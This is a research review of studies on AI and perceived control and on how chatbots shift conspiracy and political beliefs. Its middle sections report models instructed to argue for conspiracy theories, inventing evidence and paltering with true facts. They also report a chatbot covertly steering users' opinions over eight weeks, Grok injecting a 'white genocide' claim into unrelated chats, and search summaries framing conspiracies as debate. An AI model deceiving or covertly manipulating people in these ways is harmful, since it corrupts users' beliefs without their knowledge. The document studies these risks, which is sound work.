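*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) measured people's sense of control in a preregistered experiment, analysing answers from 1,198 British adults. Each participant read three short texts about how the state handles taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some texts described officials doing the work as they do now. Others described AI doing routine parts of it and listed the advantages. A third set listed the same advantages but added a paragraph about one of three risks: the state would become dependent on AI, people would struggle to challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

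After each text, participants rated two statements, one about the country losing control over important government decisions and one about "anonymous forces" making decisions that affect their lives. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average sense of lost control was 4.14 after the texts about officials, about 4.5 after the texts that gave only the benefits of AI, and between 5.36 and 5.43 when the text included a risk. The share of participants above the midpoint of the scale was 45% after reading about officials and 82% after reading about dependence on AI.

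The risk paragraphs had an effect of 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations, larger than the 0.58 that Stojanov and colleagues got by having people recall a helpless moment. But the two effects are not quite comparable, because the paragraphs stated that people would have trouble reversing, understanding or challenging the state's decisions, and participants then agreed that the country was losing control of those decisions. Some of the effect is just people understanding what they had read. The texts were also hypothetical, and the researchers measured the effect immediately, so it may have faded by the next day.

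The texts without risks also lowered people's sense of control, though by less (0.25 standard deviations). This result is harder to dismiss because nothing in those texts warned about control. Average trust in the government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. Both results are compatible with compensatory control theory, which holds that a competent government is one of the things that reassure people who feel powerless. If governments use AI well, people might feel less in control without having much reason to look for a conspiracy.

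The wording of the second statement, like that of the New Zealand question about other people having too much power, is already close to an item in a conspiracy questionnaire. This is a problem for linking the experiment to conspiracy belief.

### What people gain from using AI

The experiment was about the state using AI on citizens. People who use AI for their own purposes describe a different experience. When Rainie and Anderson asked users how often they felt certain ways when thinking about AI, 23% said they felt empowered always or very often, compared with 13% who felt anxious, 7% who felt obsolete and 5% who felt useless. More users thought AI had improved their decision-making than worsened it (39% and 6%), and the same was true of their self-confidence (37% and 7%).

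Gottfried and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among all adults, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only half of adults used chatbots, so these shares are equivalent to about 60% and 10% of users.

People seem to be more pessimistic about AI's effect on others than on themselves. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 55% of adults were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically, but 42% of AI users said it had improved their own critical thinking and only 8% said it had made it worse. Either these users overestimate how much AI has helped them, or the public is more worried about society than its experience justifies, or both.

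None of these questions measured perceived control directly. The users had also chosen to use chatbots, and people who felt worse for it may have stopped. Some users may feel capable only when a chatbot is available, since 39% said they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers.

In health care, AI's effect on people's sense of control depends heavily on who is using it. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 49% of users said a chatbot had played a role in managing a medical condition. Patients who understand their test results before they see a doctor can ask better questions and take more part in treatment decisions. If the chatbot is wrong, they may feel more in control while actually having less.

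Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI in tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. Of the tasks surveyed, people were least willing to let AI decide on insurance claims, where it might work against the patient.

People can also act together to gain some control over how AI affects them, for example by voting down a data centre in their town. But the vote gives them no say in what AI companies build elsewhere.

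### Does worry about AI go with conspiracy belief?

The closest to a direct test is a study by Zhao and colleagues, who knew of only one earlier study, which compared conspiracy mentality with attitudes to AI. Their ten questions covered theories that governments and companies use AI against the public and theories that AI itself is plotting. People who felt that AI had taken away control over their lives were much more likely to believe these theories (a correlation of 0.54).

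This link is far stronger than the one between control and conspiracy belief in general, probably partly because of the questions asked. One of the theories is that AI collects information to control humanity, and anyone who believes that has good reason to feel less in control because of AI. Another is that governments and corporations use AI to monitor people constantly, in breach of their privacy, and some respondents may have agreed with it because they had read about real surveillance.

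Fear for society had a slightly stronger link with these beliefs (0.63). Based on the published correlations, controlling for this fear reduces the link with lack of control from 0.54 to about 0.30. Zhao and colleagues also tested which feelings could explain why people who saw AI as more autonomous believed more of the theories. Fear for society explained some of this link. Lack of control explained much less, and its effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

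The researchers then ran three experiments with fictional apps. Participants read that an app either needed its users' instructions or acted by itself, and that it served either its users or the company behind it. They rated theories about the app from 1 to 7, for example that governments or corporations used it to collect personal information to control society.

| Experiment | People | Needs instructions | Acts by itself | Serves users | Serves the company |
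|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, US | 400 | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| Banking chatbot, US | 400 | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Shopping app, US and China | 797 | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

All the differences were significant, with d between about 0.3 and 0.6. But even the highest average was below the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant still tended to doubt the theories. American participants believed them more than Chinese participants did, apparently because the Americans were more concerned about privacy.

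These experiments show that people are more suspicious of AI when it acts independently or serves someone else's interests. That seems fairly sensible, since an app that works for its developers is more likely to misuse people's data. The experiments do not show that losing control makes people conspiratorial, because the researchers changed the app's description and measured fear for society, not perceived control. They also did not measure conspiracy mentality, so it is unclear whether anyone became more suspicious of anything besides the app.

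No published study appears to link exposure to automation, or fear of losing work to AI, with conspiracy mentality or with conspiracy theories about other subjects. The link is inferred from studies of other threats. PsyPost's *Feelings of anxiety and lack of control about COVID-19* (2021), for example, describes a survey of 783 Slovaks taken about a week after Slovakia's first COVID-19 case. Those who felt anxious or lacked control because of the pandemic believed more conspiracy theories about it. The tornado survey and the 1999 survey about the millennium bug are similar. All three show only correlations, and AI differs from a virus or a storm in that many people who worry about it also find it useful.

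## How far AI systems can move conspiracy beliefs

Whether or not AI makes people feel powerless, it can change conspiracy beliefs directly by talking to people about them. In several experiments, a conversation of a few minutes could substantially strengthen or weaken these beliefs.

### The 2024 debunking experiments

The first widely known result was good news. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarised each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Participants chosen at random then discussed their theory with the model, which was instructed to talk them out of it. The rest discussed a neutral topic. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

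In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among those who did not. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Follow-ups with participants from the first experiment after ten days and two months found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. About 14% did not return, but even if they had all gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

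These figures come from the original analysis. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues corrected the data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The main finding is still a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months.

The result fits poorly with compensatory control theory. If people believed in conspiracies mainly because they needed the world to feel orderly, facts should not have moved them much. Many apparently believed a theory partly because nobody had answered their particular evidence for it. The effect was smaller (5.8 points) among people who called the theory extremely important to how they see the world, so the need for order could still matter for the most committed believers.

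Other experiments have also found that talking with AI reduces conspiracy beliefs. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that these dialogues also work on people who think they are talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots work even though people see them as AI. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report that such dialogues also work against some of the oldest and most harmful theories.

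A review of nine trials, cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), found an average reduction in conspiracy belief of 0.45 standard deviations. One conversation therefore shifts belief in the theory discussed several times as far as a national loss of control would, even on the earlier, generous estimate of 0.12.

### The same method in reverse

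A model that can talk people out of a theory might also talk them into one. Costello and colleagues tested this in the 2026 experiments that produced the chemtrails conversation. The four experiments involved 3,996 Americans, and the researchers kept only people whose confidence in their chosen theory was between 25 and 75. They then randomly instructed the model to argue for or against the theory. Choosing unsure people made the comparison fair, because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many other ways, and it gave everyone room to move in either direction.

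The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Among its 1,092 participants, dialogues promoting a conspiracy theory raised belief by an average of 13.6 points and dialogues debunking one lowered it by 12.1 points, a difference in size that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Large changes were more common with debunking, which moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promoting. Promoting dialogues seem to have persuaded many people that a theory might have something to it, while debunking dialogues seem to have persuaded a smaller number to drop it almost completely.

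The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o that OpenAI offered at the time, with its safeguards in place. The model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was told to. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model was told to argue for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it was told to argue against it.

Participants also liked the AI better when it was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5 when it promoted the theory and 3.84 when it debunked it. They said the promoting AI gave them more new information (6.15 versus 5.14 out of 10) and was less adversarial, but no more or less biased. The pattern was the same in the second experiment. Participants had picked theories they half believed, so they probably preferred the promoting AI because it agreed with them, while the debunking AI told them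 they might have been foolish. Their trust in AI in general rose after both kinds of conversation, and in the first experiment it rose slightly more after the promoting kind.

### Correcting the record

Before leaving, all participants to whom an AI had argued for a conspiracy theory read a notice that it had probably made false claims. They then talked to a second copy of the model, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation.

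Beliefs that an AI had just created were easy to undo, which is somewhat reassuring, but the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The correction came within minutes, the researchers admitted to the deception, and the second model had the exact claims the first had made. Outside a study, people trying to correct a false belief rarely know which claims produced it, and the person who holds it may have repeated it for months.

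### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, with 818 participants, instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.55 points. The instruction barely affected the debunking dialogues, which still lowered belief by 11 points.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the promoting dialogues, the model did not really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it once it began to present accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory, but with about 64% of the standard model's effect.

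That remaining effect is a reason to be cautious about relying on fact-checkers. Even in the second experiment, in which the model was free to invent evidence, the most accurate quarter of the dialogues promoting conspiracy theories raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average. The researchers call this use of true statements to mislead "paltering", and checking claims one by one would not catch it. They did not preregister the third experiment separately, so they treat all its results as exploratory, but the drop in persuasiveness was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

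### Newer models

In the fourth experiment, the researchers used four of the most advanced models at the time, kept each company's normal safeguards, and allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results of the promoting dialogues in all four experiments.

| Model | Share of dialogues in which it argued for the theory | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
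| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 85% | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theory even though it was instructed to argue for it, so it lowered belief. This is the best evidence that a company can build a capable model that won't argue for conspiracy theories. The other three models readily argued for the theory and raised belief more than GPT-4o had. They also lowered belief more when debunking (17 to 25 points, against 11 to 13 for GPT-4o).

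Part of the difference may come from length, since the newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation and standard GPT-4o about 1,250. It probably does not come from more false claims. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest effect of the four models, yet its share of false claims was less than half that of Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4. This comparison covers only three models, but it fits the findings of much larger experiments on politics.

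### What people would post

The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. On this measure, debunking did have a larger effect than promoting the theory. After debunking dialogues, the share of people who would publicly post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After promoting dialogues, the share who would post in favour rose by about 9 points with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, though neither rise was quite statistically significant. There was no detectable change with Gemini 3 Pro.

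The researchers suggest that people are careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, an AI that promotes conspiracy theories would do less harm than its effect on private belief suggests, because the people it convinced would mostly keep quiet. But they would also be harder to notice, and they could still act on their beliefs in a secret ballot without risking their reputations. The posts in the study were imaginary because the researchers did not want to put real conspiracy theories online, so we can only infer what people would do with a real audience of friends.

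### When the facts are not in yet

AI can most easily debunk old conspiracy theories, such as those about Kennedy's murder or the Moon landings, because people have investigated them for decades. New theories spread before there is much evidence against them. Less than a week after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, 50% of Americans had heard claims that the shooting was staged, and 38% had heard claims that Democratic operatives had planned it. Only 11% believed the first claim and 12% the second.

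Those figures come from a national survey cited in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after that shooting and another 6 to 8 days after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analysed answers from 472 people in the first and 1,042 in the second, all of whom suspected a conspiracy. Half of the participants talked to a Google model that tried to change their minds. The others either read a fact-checked list of 15 points about the event or debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

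Compared with the cats-and-dogs group, belief in the participant's own theory fell by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after Kirk's murder. Compared with the fact-list group, it fell by 5.6 and 6.5 points. The list and the model drew on much the same facts, so being able to answer a person's own argument seems to add a good deal to the effect.

The researchers also classified every sentence the model wrote. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on facts and logic than it does with classic theories (by 9.7 percentage points). It more often pointed out how little was known, recommended reliable sources and asked people what evidence would change their minds. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in that case the model argued much as it does with classic theories.

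Both events happened after the models were trained, so the researchers had to add a summary of confirmed facts, debunked rumours and open questions to the models' instructions. In 34 conversations, the model still generated false denials that Kirk had been murdered.

What counts as success is also less clear here. Talking someone out of the belief that the government faked the Moon landings makes their beliefs more accurate, but reducing their suspicion a week after a shooting does so only if there was no plot, and the model lacked the evidence to tell. Encouraging people to wait for evidence is a good response. Trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting did not rise, which seems right because officials had explained very little.

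Evidence that the effects lasted is weak. After police caught a second would-be assassin two months after the first attempt on Trump, the researchers questioned 270 of the original believers. The odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever learn the truth about the second attempt were about half as high among those who had talked to the debunking AI as among the others. But in the preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment, 872 people answered questions about a mass shooting at a Michigan church, and the debunking dialogue had made no difference to what they thought about it. Belief in popular conspiracy theories generally was 3.3 points lower among those who had the dialogue (p = 0.044), but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant after an adjustment for who returned for the follow-up.

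### What makes AI persuasive, and what it costs

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group.

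Hackenburg and colleagues found that models became only 0.43 points more persuasive when given information about the person they were talking to, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view. Many people fear that AI will persuade by learning each person's weaknesses, but making a model ten times larger had a bigger effect, about 1.6 points. Training a model to be persuasive or telling it to fill the conversation with facts and evidence helped most. The fact-heavy instruction was 27% more effective than just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, while storytelling and appeals to people's moral values did worse. Each extra checkable claim added about 0.3 points.

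The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that a model using every available method would move people by about 16 points, or 26 among those initially opposed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

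Falsehoods do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on this study and on most of the conspiracy experiments, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that lies are not more compelling than truth. A likelier explanation for the falsehoods is that a model pushed to produce one claim after another runs short of true ones. That would explain why telling a model to be accurate makes it much less persuasive when it promotes conspiracy theories but only slightly less when it debunks them, since there are far more facts against most of these theories than for them.

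A second team, led by Hause Lin, studied real elections. In its largest experiment, 2,306 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than political advertising usually does. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The models had instructions to stick to facts, but those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

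These effects faded more than the 2024 debunking effect did. After a month, about a third of the shift remained in Lin's American experiment, and 36% to 42% remained in the British one. This may be because people hear about politics every day, which gives the other side many chances to win them back, whereas few people regularly hear arguments about the Kennedy assassination.

AI also does well against human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that AI chatbots were more persuasive than short videos of human advocates, but the videos lasted a minute at most and were not interactive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) is a fairer comparison, and it also found that AI was more persuasive. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI had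 sizeable effects on people's political actions, including signing petitions, as well as on their views. Political action may be easier to influence than posting about a conspiracy theory, because few people are embarrassed to sign a petition.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved readers by 9.7 points on average. Labelling the messages as AI-generated made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it. Suspecting the source's motives may make people harder to persuade than knowing it is an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a model is less persuasive to people who think it has a political bias.

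### AI summaries in a search engine

In all these experiments, researchers told a model which side to take. Most people encounter AI in ordinary products, such as search result summaries, that have no such instructions.

In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) collected Google's results for a week in January 2026 for searches about chemtrails and "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that conspiracy theorists describe as a plot to monitor and confine residents. Some searches were neutral, and others used words a believer might use, such as "15 minute city segregation".

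The believers' searches produced noticeably different summaries from the neutral ones. For chemtrails, a theory from the 1990s, the summaries rarely mentioned the conspiracy theory and generally rejected it when they did, but they tended only to call it misinformation. Judging by the experiments, this is the least effective way to debunk a claim, because people change their minds when they get a detailed answer to their own evidence.

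The summaries did worse on the newer theory. Of those about 15-minute cities, 12.5% presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. This looks like the problem the model faced after the Trump shooting, except that here no researchers supplied a list of what was known. When a theory is new, a system that summarises the web has little to draw on besides the theory's supporters and a few neutral pages. One summary also cited a page selling a book by a prominent conspiracy theorist.

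Google replied that the summaries match web content to the words of a search, that the vast majority are accurate, and that it uses mistakes to improve them. The first point is fair, as the researchers found that ordinary search results for the same phrases also led to videos and posts promoting the theories. But a summary differs from a list of results because it gives one confident answer, and many people read no further.

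The study covered two theories over one week, and it measured what Google displayed, not what people came to believe. A single lukewarm paragraph presumably has a much smaller effect than a nine-minute argument, but far more people read such summaries than will ever take part in a debunking dialogue.

### What paid participants cannot show

All the experiments show what a persuasive conversation can do, but not how often one happens outside a study. The researchers recruited and paid participants, removed those who were not paying attention, and had the rest discuss a particular subject.

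Belief still fell by 11 points when Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated their experiment with people from a supplier known for inattentive respondents. In the Trump experiment, 32 paid participants left the debunking dialogue before the end, compared with 3 who left the chat about cats and dogs. The researchers counted those who left as unpersuaded, so the reported effects allow for them. Many more people would presumably leave at home, where nobody pays them to stay.

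Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla compared quiet persuasion during everyday chatbot use with the single, openly persuasive conversation used in the usual experiments. They built a chatbot on the models Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2 and paid people to use it for whatever they liked. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to groups. For some, over the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's own opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation in a survey at the end.

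Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

The main reason is that the subject rarely came up. The researchers had picked it because it touches on jobs and money, and midway through they added news stories and suggested topics to encourage conversations about it. Still, 40% of the users never saw it mentioned, and those who did typically saw a few sentences in a conversation about something else. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received at least one persuasive message was 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity does not fully explain the small effect. Another reason is that a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument.

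Users of the modified chatbot were a little more likely than users of the unmodified one to say it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would have more effect but would also be easier to catch. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, and newspapers soon reported it.

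It is hard to say how far this applies to conspiracy theories. Most people have little reason to ask a chatbot about universal basic income, but someone who has just seen a video about chemtrails may well ask whether it is true, without an experiment paying for the conversation. Much then depends on how the chatbot responds when nobody has told it which side to take, and the search audit is some of the little evidence on that.

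The models also keep changing. In a separate paid survey, Velez and colleagues found that a single conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions on universal basic income by 0.82 standard deviations, and one with DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56. No published experiment appears to have asked models newer than Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 to argue for a conspiracy theory, so nobody outside the companies knows whether the latest ones would refuse, as GPT-5.2 mostly did.

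## Are uncertain or suspicious people easier to manipulate?

The AI dialogues changed the average participant's views a great deal. The worry about AI depends on a more specific claim, that people unsettled by AI-driven change are easier to manipulate than they would otherwise be. This claim conflates three states. A person may be unsure whether a particular claim is true, such as that their bank uses AI to turn down loans. They may be living through uncertain times and have no idea what their job will look like in five years. Or they may distrust official sources and assume that the bank and its regulator are lying, in which case they may not feel uncertain at all.

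### Being unsure about one claim

People who are unsure about a claim change their minds more than others, even when everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose two people learn of the same evidence, which is 1.7 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. To update correctly, each person multiplies their odds by this likelihood ratio of 1.7. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely had odds of 1 to 1, which become 1.7 to 1, or 63%. Someone who thought it 5% likely had odds of 1 to 19, which become 1.7 to 19, or about 8%.

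| Starting belief | After evidence for the claim | After equally strong evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 63% | 37% |
| 95% | 97% | 92% |

The person in the middle moves 13 points and the others 2 or 3, though all three treated the evidence the same way. In the experiments with promoting dialogues, all the participants started out unsure. The 13.6-point rise in the first experiment is roughly what evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.7 or 1.8 would produce in such people, so it doesn't suggest they were unusually gullible. If AI raises many new questions on which people have no settled view, people will be easier for both honest and dishonest persuaders to move.

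People do not follow this arithmetic exactly. Evidence that takes someone from 50 to 38 should take someone at 90 only to about 85. But in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), participants rated their belief in their chosen theory at 81 on average, and a debunking dialogue lowered that belief by 13 points compared with an unrelated chat. The unsure participants in other experiments had moved about as far. Starting belief did not reliably affect the size of the drop. Perhaps people who rate a theory at 95 on a slider are expressing loyalty to it more than a considered probability.

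Being unsure does carry one extra risk, because people who know little about a subject have little to check an argument against. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave psychology students 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics and probability, and asked how confident they were in each answer. Each student then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

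The first conversation was always about a question on which the student felt very sure. If the model disagreed with the student, it persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 57% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. On questions where students had little confidence, right answers were no longer more persuasive. In the first experiment, the model succeeded 82% of the time with wrong answers and 76% with right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These students were easier to mislead because they knew little about the question, which is a separate matter from feeling anxious or powerless.

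### Living in uncertain times

In the psychologist Arie Kruglanski's theory, need for closure is the wish for any definite answer over continued confusion. When this wish is strong, people seize on an early answer and hold on to it against later evidence. If uncertain times strengthen the wish, they make people easier to influence at first and harder to influence afterwards. Whoever spoke first would have the advantage, and rumours usually appear before investigators finish their work.

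Average susceptibility could therefore rise or fall. In the University of Groningen's *Watch out for invisible influencing* (2023), Bob Fennis, who studies social influence, says research has found that people with a low need for closure and people who are open to new experiences are more receptive to influence. If so, people who crave certainty should generally be harder to influence, at least once they have settled on a view.

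Two experiments run days after the attacks on Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk come closest to testing whether early beliefs are hard to shift. All the participants already suspected a conspiracy, so they should have been holding on to their first answer, yet the AI lowered their belief by about 7 points. In the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues found that belief fell slightly more among people who started out more convinced, by about 1.6 extra points for every additional 10 points of starting belief. The Trump experiment showed no such difference. Neither result suggests that strong early beliefs were especially hard to shift.

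The dialogues did move people less than dialogues about older conspiracy theories had, but the lack of facts could explain that. In the promoting experiments, participants gave up their new beliefs within minutes during corrective conversations, which also counts against the idea that first answers stick. But none of these studies measured need for closure or compared people in calm and unsettled periods, so they don't refute the theory.

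### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much less gullible than most of us assume. In his view, they decide whom and what to believe using a set of mental checks called epistemic vigilance. They compare a claim with what they already know, judge the arguments for it, and remember who has misled them before. Costello and colleagues cite this view as a possible reason why mass persuasion usually fails. If he is right, uncertain times would not make people easy to manipulate, because worried people still have these checks.

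There is evidence that people respond to reasons. In *Just the Facts*, one version of the AI was told to persuade without evidence or logical argument, so it relied on stories and appeals to empathy. It reduced belief by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the ordinary version. This shows that people can tell an argument from the lack of one, but they are much worse at telling real evidence from invented evidence, as the promoting dialogues showed.

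Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from a source's record. Some students had an assistant that argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and others had one that was always right. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the bad assistant less. In the fifth conversation, it persuaded 61% of them, compared with 95% for the good assistant. When students weren't told the correct answers, the two assistants were about equally persuasive (89% and 90%).

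In a later, harder test, the assistant tried to talk students out of correct answers that they were, on average, 95% confident in. When students got no feedback, the assistant that had been wrong four times still succeeded 48% of the time, even though the instructions had warned students that it might be wrong. Most students started out trusting the assistant, and their trust fell only when they saw proof of its mistakes.

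People do seem to be vigilant, but only when they know the subject or get prompt feedback. They have both when they ask a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet, but neither when they ask who was behind an assassination. The students did badly even though nothing threatened their sense of control, which suggests that AI can deceive a population in an ordinary state of mind.

A warning might make people more careful. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) cites an earlier analysis of 12 studies in which people who were warned before a message changed their minds less (an average correlation of 0.18). *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning also helps with AI. But in *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 9.1 points among people who knew the AI would try to change their minds and by 10.9 points among those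 who did not, a difference that was not statistically reliable. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so it would probably have missed a one-third reduction in the effect.

A warning that works also has a downside, because general suspicion makes people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. In *Just the Facts*, the AI was arguing against conspiracy theories, so any participants whom the warning made harder to persuade would have kept their false beliefs.

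### Distrusting official sources

Suspicion might make people reject messages from governments, scientists and large news organisations and become more open to anyone who seems to be an outsider. Conspiracy theories encourage this by dividing the world into people who are telling the lie and people who have seen through it. If so, suspicious people are no more gullible in general, but a manipulator who poses as an outsider could persuade them when a health ministry couldn't.

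*Not Who You Think* (Anspach and Carlson, 2024) partly supports the idea that suspicious people are easier to manipulate. In a preregistered experiment with 1,079 Americans, exposure to fake news increased false beliefs most among people with little trust in the mainstream media, the elderly and, surprisingly, people with high information literacy. But people who trusted the government were more likely to hold false beliefs even without exposure to fake news. The study does not show that distrustful people reject true official statements.

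Distrustful people often say they do their own research, which can backfire. Across five experiments, *Do Your Own Research* (Aslett et al.) found that searching online to check false news articles made people more likely to believe them. In one experiment with 3,006 participants, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false claims as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. This is probably because searches about a false story lead to more false stories. The participants searched because researchers asked them to, and people who already distrust newspapers would presumably pick worse results.

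The AI dialogues give less support to the idea that suspicion blocks the official account. After the Kirk shooting, the debunking dialogue raised trust in the official explanation among people who suspected a plot by 5 points more than an unrelated chat did, but by only about 2 points more than a plain list of facts, a difference that could be due to chance. Suspicious people also don't seem to regard AI as part of the establishment. In *Just the Facts*, people who described a conspiracy theory they believed trusted AI about as much as people who did not. This is good when an AI system is accurate, but their suspicion would not protect them from an inaccurate one.

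### Who moves furthest

Several experiments recorded what participants were like before they talked to an AI. This makes it possible to see who changed their minds most.

| Characteristic | Type of dialogue | Difference in how far people moved |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in AI | Debunking | 2.1 points further per step on a 7-point scale |
| More trust in AI | Promoting and debunking | 5.4 points further per standard deviation |
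| More frequent use of AI | Promoting and debunking | 4.2 points less |
| More education | Promoting and debunking | 1.6 points less |
| More open-minded thinking | Debunking | 3.7 points further per standard deviation |
| Found earlier counterarguments weak | Debunking | 3.5 points less per standard deviation |
| Stronger starting belief | Debunking | No reliable difference |
| Friends and family share the belief | Debunking | No reliable difference |

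The rows that combine both kinds of dialogue add how far a person would move towards a theory to how far they would move away from it. This total was 17.5 points for the quarter of people hardest to move and 39.1 points for the quarter easiest to move.

Generally suspicious people seem about as easy to persuade in a conversation with AI as anyone else. Costello and colleagues included conspiracy mentality in their analysis for three of the four promoting experiments, and it was not among the strongest predictors, which were trust in AI and frequency of use. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference either.

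Trust in AI may matter, but it doesn't explain most of the effect. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points after a debunking dialogue. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested AI agents that tried to manipulate people's financial and emotional decisions. Trust in AI did not reliably predict who was susceptible (p = 0.09 for one outcome and 0.73 for the other).

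Frequent AI users were harder to sway, which is mildly reassuring because more people use AI every year. But frequent users may have been more knowledgeable or sceptical to begin with.

### Feeling powerless before a persuasive message

In a few experiments, researchers have lowered people's sense of control and then tried to influence them. *Revisiting the agentic shift* (Fennis and Aarts, 2012) reports laboratory and field studies in which people with a weakened sense of control obeyed authority more readily, complied more with requests, and were more prone to the bystander effect, the tendency not to help when other people are present. These are changes in behaviour, and a person can comply with a request without believing anything false.

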